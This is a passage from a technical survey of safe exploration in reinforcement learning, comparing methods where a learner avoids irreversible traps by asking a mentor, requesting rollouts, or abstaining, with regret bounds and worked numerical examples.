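A policy is *worst-case self-optimising* for a class of environments if, with probability 1, its lower long-run average reward is at least $W_\nu^*$ in each environment $\nu$ in the class. Against the grim trigger, $W_\nu^*$ is 1, so a learner that always defects reaches this value.

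Ryabko and Hutter prove that such a policy exists for every countable class of environments that satisfy a version of value-stability. The learner must be able to return to an average of $W_\nu^*$ after any $k$ bad actions, with a loss that grows more slowly than $k$. If only its upper average has to reach the target, the learner does not need to recover quickly.

Suppose the left door leads to two slot machines that pay 0.9 and 0.3 on average, and the right door leads to two that pay 0.5 and 0.1. Then the target $W_\nu^*$ is 0.5. To meet it, a learner that goes right has to find the better machine and play it almost all the time, while a learner that goes left needs to play its better machine in only a third of the rounds.

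The worst trap anywhere in the environment determines the target, even if the learner never goes near it. If one button permanently ends all reward, $W_\nu^*$ is zero and every policy is worst-case self-optimising. Every policy is also worst-case self-optimising in the original two-door problem.

### Supplying prior knowledge

A learner that knows which door leads to heaven can choose that door. Plaut and colleagues cite work in which the learner knows from the start exactly which actions are unsafe, and other work in which it knows one completely safe policy and returns to its starting point from time to time.

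*Online Resource Allocation with an Endogenous Markov State* (2026) studies a learner that accepts or declines requests without knowing how often each type will arrive, and whose decisions change the state of the system. If the learner knows which group of states it should end up in and how to get there, its regret stays bounded as $T$ grows when the planning problem has a unique and well-behaved solution, and grows no faster than $\sqrt T$ when the solution is merely unique. If it does not know the right group, there are two cases such that any policy has regret of at least a constant times $T-1$ in one of them.

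Kosoy points out that for any task a person can do, somebody already has the necessary knowledge, but much of it is intuitive and hard to specify formally. It may be easier to let the learner ask.

### Asking only when there is something to learn

If a *mentor* who knows the way makes the first choice between the two doors, the learner goes to heaven and never needs to ask for help again. In a larger environment, the learner may keep meeting new doors and has to decide at which ones to ask. If it asked in every round, it would never do better than the mentor, and the mentor would have to make every choice.

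Cohen and colleagues' agent, Mentee, keeps one Bayesian mixture of environments and another of policies that the mentor might be following. It usually takes the action that looks best under its current beliefs and explores only by letting the mentor act. Like Inq, it explores more when it expects to learn more, in this case about the mentor as well as the environment.

As with Inq, the probability that Mentee explores, and so asks for help, goes to zero. If Mentee's horizon stays bounded and its mixtures include the true environment and the mentor's true policy, its value in the limit is at least as high as the mentor's. It can be higher because Mentee plans for itself once it has learned enough.

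Cohen and colleagues tested this on a 10 × 10 grid with walls, traps and dispensers that gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. An agent that entered a trap lost 30 points in every later round. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. On average over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward than the mentor or any of three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor in about 7% of steps.

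The theorem still does not guarantee that Mentee stays out of hell. It compares what Mentee earns with what the mentor would earn from the situation Mentee has reached. At the two doors, Mentee asks the mentor only with some probability and otherwise guesses. If it guesses wrong, it ends up in hell, where the mentor could do no better, so the guarantee still holds. Cohen and colleagues say that only the exploration is safe, and that Mentee may still destroy itself by acting on a false belief.

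### Delegative reinforcement learning

Kosoy's method measures regret from the first round, so falling into a trap counts in full. The learner knows the rewards and has a finite list of $N$ hypotheses. Each hypothesis describes a Markov decision process with finitely many states, together with the mentor's policy in it. One of the hypotheses must be true. Kosoy also requires the mentor to be *$\epsilon$-sane*, which means that in every state the mentor

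- never takes an action that lowers the best reward attainable in the long run, and
- takes an optimal action with a probability of more than $\epsilon$.

The algorithm is a form of posterior sampling, with a safety check before every action:

1. At the start of each interval, draw a hypothesis according to its current probability and adopt its optimal policy.
2. Before taking an action, check whether every remaining hypothesis gives the mentor some chance of taking it here. If so, the action is safe, because a sane mentor never enters a trap. Take it.
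3. Otherwise, let the mentor act, and observe what the mentor does and what happens next.
4. Update the probabilities after every round, and permanently discard any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold. If this removes the hypothesis from step 1, take safe actions or delegate until the interval ends.

Delegation is informative because the mentor would act differently under each hypothesis. At the two doors, the learner might draw the hypothesis that heaven is on the left. Under the other hypothesis, a sane mentor would never go left, so the learner delegates. The mentor goes left, which rules out the other hypothesis.

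Kosoy discounts rewards by a factor of $\gamma$ per round, so roughly the next $M = 1/(1-\gamma)$ rounds matter. Average regret per round is at most of order $M^{-1/4}$, and the learner delegates about $M^{1/4}$ times. If $M$ grows 10,000-fold, the bound on average regret falls tenfold and the number of delegations rises tenfold.

Kosoy's learner is measured against the optimal policy, even though the mentor may be far from optimal. If no action is dangerous, a mentor who acts completely at random is $\epsilon$-sane for a small enough $\epsilon$. A learner that always delegated to this mentor would do badly, but Kosoy's learner approaches the optimum.

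The bound is very loose for short periods. It also contains the factor

$$\Bigl(N^6 \ln N\,\bigl(\tfrac1\epsilon + A\bigr)(\bar t + 1)\Bigr)^{1/4},$$

where $A$ is the number of actions and $\bar t$ is roughly the reward lost through an ordinary, non-fatal mistake. With ten hypotheses, two actions, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\bar t = 10$, this factor is about 132. Even if we ignore a further constant, the bound is below the maximum possible regret only when $M$ exceeds 300 million. The learner must also fix its settings in advance for a particular discount factor.

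### Rollouts instead of advice

Maillard and colleagues (2019), in *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics*, give the learner a different kind of help. The learner specifies a policy and receives a *rollout*, a sample of what would happen if it followed that policy from its current state. The helper must be able to show the learner these consequences but doesn't need to know what the learner should do.

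In a large class of processes with traps, regret over $T$ rounds grows as $\sqrt T$, and the rollouts need about $\ln T$ steps in total. For a million rounds, ignoring constants, that means a regret of 1,000 and 14 rollout steps. In simulated grid worlds, the algorithm did better than UCRL and another standard optimistic algorithm.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) note in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that the bounds depend on a measure of how harmful an irreversible action can be. In the worst case, both the regret and the number of rollouts grow in proportion to $T$.

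### Multiplying instead of adding

Plaut, Zhu and Russell worry about surgical robots and autonomous weapons that learn by trying every possible behaviour. They first study learners whose only aim is to avoid catastrophe, by which they mean any irreparable harm. In each round the learner sees a situation $x_t$ and either takes an action $y_t$ or asks the mentor, whose action then takes effect. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ is the probability of getting through the round without a catastrophe, given that none has happened so far. The probability of getting through all $T$ rounds is therefore the product of the payoffs. Regret is the difference between the mentor's product and the learner's. With $\pi^m(x)$ for the mentor's action in situation $x$,

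$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^T \mu_t\bigl(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)\bigr) \;-\; \prod_{t=1}^T \mu_t(x_t,y_t).$$

A learner that is 99.9% safe in every round has an average payoff of 0.999 but only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds. Plaut, Zhu and Russell therefore require the total regret, not just the average regret per round, to go to zero as $T$ grows, while the number of questions the learner asks grows more slowly than $T$. In their setting, the learner never observes the payoffs, because in reality it would see only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was.

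To learn anything from an answer, the learner must be able to apply it in other situations. Plaut, Zhu and Russell call their assumption *local generalisation*. If situations are points in an $n$-dimensional space, there is a constant $L$ such that for any two situations $x$ and $x'$,

$$\bigl|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\bigr| \;\le\; L\,\|x-x'\| .$$

In other words, what the mentor would do in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one.

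This assumption alone is not enough. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that if an algorithm's number of questions grows more slowly than $T$, its worst-case regret approaches 1. In that worst case, the mentor is perfectly safe and the learner is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

The proof divides the situations between 0 and 1 into many short sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, and the other is slightly dangerous near the middle. Which one is safe varies from section to section, so an answer in one section gives no information about the next. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million rounds and 1,000 questions, with $L = 1$. The learner has no answer for at least 9,000 sections, so it guesses wrong in roughly 450,000 rounds. Each wrong guess carries a risk of at most 0.005%, and half that on average. Together, these risks reduce the chance of survival to about 1 in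 77,000.

### Mentors with learnable policies

The proof works because the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated. Plaut, Zhu and Russell therefore assume that it belongs to a class of policies that the learner knows, and that this class is simple enough to learn when mistakes do no lasting harm. With two actions, either of the following is enough:

- **Finite Littlestone dimension.** This dimension is the number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best possible learner when some policy in the class is always right.
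- **Finite VC dimension and smooth situations.** The VC dimension is the largest number of situations for which the class contains a policy for every combination of actions. "Smooth" means that the environment cannot concentrate the situations in a very small region.

Suppose the mentor brakes whenever an obstacle is closer than some fixed distance, which the learner does not know. The class of such rules has VC dimension 1 but infinite Littlestone dimension, because an adversary can keep choosing distances ever closer to the threshold. If the distances are spread out, few fall in the range where the learner is still unsure.

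The algorithm runs exponential weighting over the policies in the class, updating the weights only when it asks the mentor, which it does at random times. This keeps the number of mistakes low. Before taking an action, it also asks the mentor whenever the current situation is far from every earlier one in which it saw the mentor take that action. This limits the harm from each mistake.

Ignoring constants and logarithms, total regret shrinks as $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$, and the number of questions grows as $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$. With one dimension and a million rounds, the learner's chance of a catastrophe is then about one percentage point higher than the mentor's, and the learner asks about 100,000 questions.

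### Earning reward in a world with traps

A learner can avoid catastrophe and still achieve nothing. Plaut, Zhu and Russell therefore posed an open problem about whether a learner with a mentor and only one attempt can keep both its regret and its number of questions below order $T$ in a process with traps. Plaut and colleagues answered yes in 2025.

The learner's total reward is compared with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, following its own sequence of states. If the mentor would have gone to heaven and the learner goes to hell, every round the learner spends there counts against it. The number of states may be infinite, so the learner may never see the same state twice. Local generalisation now also applies to the probabilities of next states, which are nearly the same when the mentor's action for one state is taken in a similar one.

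The proof builds the algorithm in three steps, each of which reduces a harder problem to an easier one:

1. **From full feedback to occasional questions.** Take an algorithm that predicts the mentor's action and normally sees the right answer every time. Ask in each round with probability $k/T$, and update the algorithm only then. If it would make $R(k)$ mistakes in $k$ rounds with full feedback, it now makes at most about $\frac{T}{k}R(k)$ in $T$ rounds.
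2. **From mistakes to catastrophes.** Follow this algorithm in familiar states, but ask if the nearest state in which the mentor gave the same action is more than $\varepsilon$ away. A mistake can then do at most $L\varepsilon$ of damage.
3. **From catastrophes to reward.** Use the same algorithm without any change. If its total damage is at most $R$ whatever the payoffs are, its regret is at most $(T+1)R$.

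The last step works because small mistakes change the future only slightly. If a mistake shifts the probabilities of the next state by 0.001, we can treat the learner as having followed the mentor with probability 99.9%. After 30 such mistakes, the learner has at most a 3% chance of being somewhere the mentor would not have been. It therefore loses at most 0.03 per round from being in worse states, plus a smaller amount from the mistakes themselves.

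Plaut and colleagues set $k = T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ and $\varepsilon = T^{-1/(n+1)}$. With these choices there are about $T/k = T^{1/(2n+2)}$ mistakes, and multiplying by $\varepsilon$ gives total damage of order $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$. Multiplying again by $T$ gives regret of order

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}},$$

ignoring constants and logarithms. The number of questions grows at the same rate. The exponent is $3/4$ for one dimension and $11/12$ for five. For a million rounds, the formulas give:

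| | One dimension | Five dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at which a state counts as unfamiliar | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Questions | 31,600 | 316,000 |
| Regret per round | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Increase in $T$ needed to halve the regret per round | 16 times | 4,096 times |

The exponent gets worse because the learner needs an answer near every state it might meet, and the number of answers needed to cover a space grows exponentially with its dimension. Traps may not be the cause, because Plaut and colleagues note that Ronald Ortner and Daniil Ryabko found the same exponent in 2012 for processes with infinitely many states in which every mistake is recoverable.

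The methods that use outside help compare as follows, with constants and logarithms left out:

| Method | Environment | Outside help | Regret | Amount of help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentee | any computable | a mentor whose policy is in a known class | in the limit, no worse than the mentor from the same situation | share of rounds goes to zero |
| Kosoy | finite list of finite processes | a safe mentor who is sometimes optimal | $M^{3/4}$ against the optimum | $M^{1/4}$ |
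| Maillard and colleagues | finite processes | rollouts | $\sqrt T$, but $T$ in the worst case | $\ln T$, but $T$ in the worst case |
| Plaut and colleagues | infinitely many states, local generalisation | a mentor whose policy is in a known, learnable class | $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ against the mentor | $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ |

### Objections to relying on a mentor

A learner that matches a dangerous mentor is dangerous too. Plaut, Zhu and Russell reply that a high-stakes application should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such mentor exists, giving up the application may be better. Their bounds hold for every finite $T$, so they also limit how quickly the learner becomes unsafe if the mentor will eventually fail. This reply is reasonable for surgery, where experienced surgeons exist, but it helps little with tasks that nobody has done before.

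Alternatively, the mentor could watch the learner and veto dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues think this is better if the mentor can recognise danger in time. But in a complex environment, a mentor may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions only because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and might not recognise the danger if the learner proposed it. A learner that explores only by copying the mentor does not rely on the mentor to recognise danger.

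The mentor must also be available. The rate of questions eventually falls to zero, but 31,600 questions in a million rounds is still a lot of work, and in five dimensions the mentor has to answer in about a third of the rounds. Plaut and colleagues suggest that an initial set of recorded examples could greatly reduce the number of questions.

The requirement that the learner measure similarity is harder to defend. The learner must calculate exactly how far the present state is from earlier ones, and Plaut and colleagues compare this with having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody knows how to build. They reply that the learner needs only the distance to the nearest relevant example, and doesn't need to know $L$ or how to describe states as points in space.

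The assumption also depends on what counts as similar. On an X-ray, a spot of 3 mm and one of 3.1 mm usually carry much the same risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, size alone would be a misleading measure of similarity, and a better one would place the two spots far apart. Choosing the measure to fit the risk makes the assumption more plausible, but finding the right measure then becomes the hard part. Some assumption of this kind is necessary. Plaut and colleagues cite a proof that without local generalisation, catastrophe is unavoidable even if the mentor's policy class has a finite VC dimension and the situations are smooth.

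Finally, Plaut and colleagues' learner may never do better than its mentor. It learns only from the mentor's answers, not from the rewards, so it cannot discover that the mentor is wrong. Mentee and Kosoy's learner can both outperform their mentors because they also model the environment. To do this, they need a Bayesian calculation over a set of hypotheses that includes the true one. Kosoy keeps the calculation manageable by allowing only finitely many hypotheses, while Mentee is an idealised agent that a computer can only approximate.

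### Doing nothing instead of asking

People also learn caution without a mentor. Someone who has had food poisoning may be more careful afterwards, and Plaut and colleagues suggested that learners might use such bad but survivable experiences. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) develops a model in which learners can do this.

In each round the learner sees an input and either *commits*, by following a policy it already has, or *abstains*. If it abstains, it receives a reward of 0 and learns nothing. If it commits, it can gain at most 1 but lose any amount. The learner knows that committing gives a positive reward for one typical input, and that this reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between inputs, so the possible loss grows with an input's distance from the typical one.

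A learner that always commits in the first round has infinite expected regret if the reward falls steadily with distance and very distant inputs are common enough to make the average distance infinite. Standard bandit algorithms commit in the first round because they begin by trying every action once.

No algorithm, however cautious, can keep its regret below order $T$ when the distance of the inputs grows in proportion to $T$. For example, suppose there are 1,000 rounds, every input is at a distance of 1,000, and $L = 1$. Committing may earn 1 each time or lose 999 each time, and the learner can find out which only by committing. It may lose 999 if it commits even once, but may miss out on 1,000 if it never does.

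Liaw and Plaut's algorithm achieves this if the inputs come independently from one fixed distribution. It commits only within a trusted region around the typical input, and only where its data do not already show that committing is harmful. The region is larger when the learner has more rounds ahead, because it can tolerate a larger loss while learning. The algorithm's bound, like that of Plaut and colleagues' method, gets exponentially worse as the number of dimensions grows.

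The model requires a safe action that is always available, which the learner at the two doors does not have. A car on a motorway may not have one either, since stopping there can be dangerous. The model also has no traps, since a bad action can cause an enormous immediate loss but does not change later inputs.
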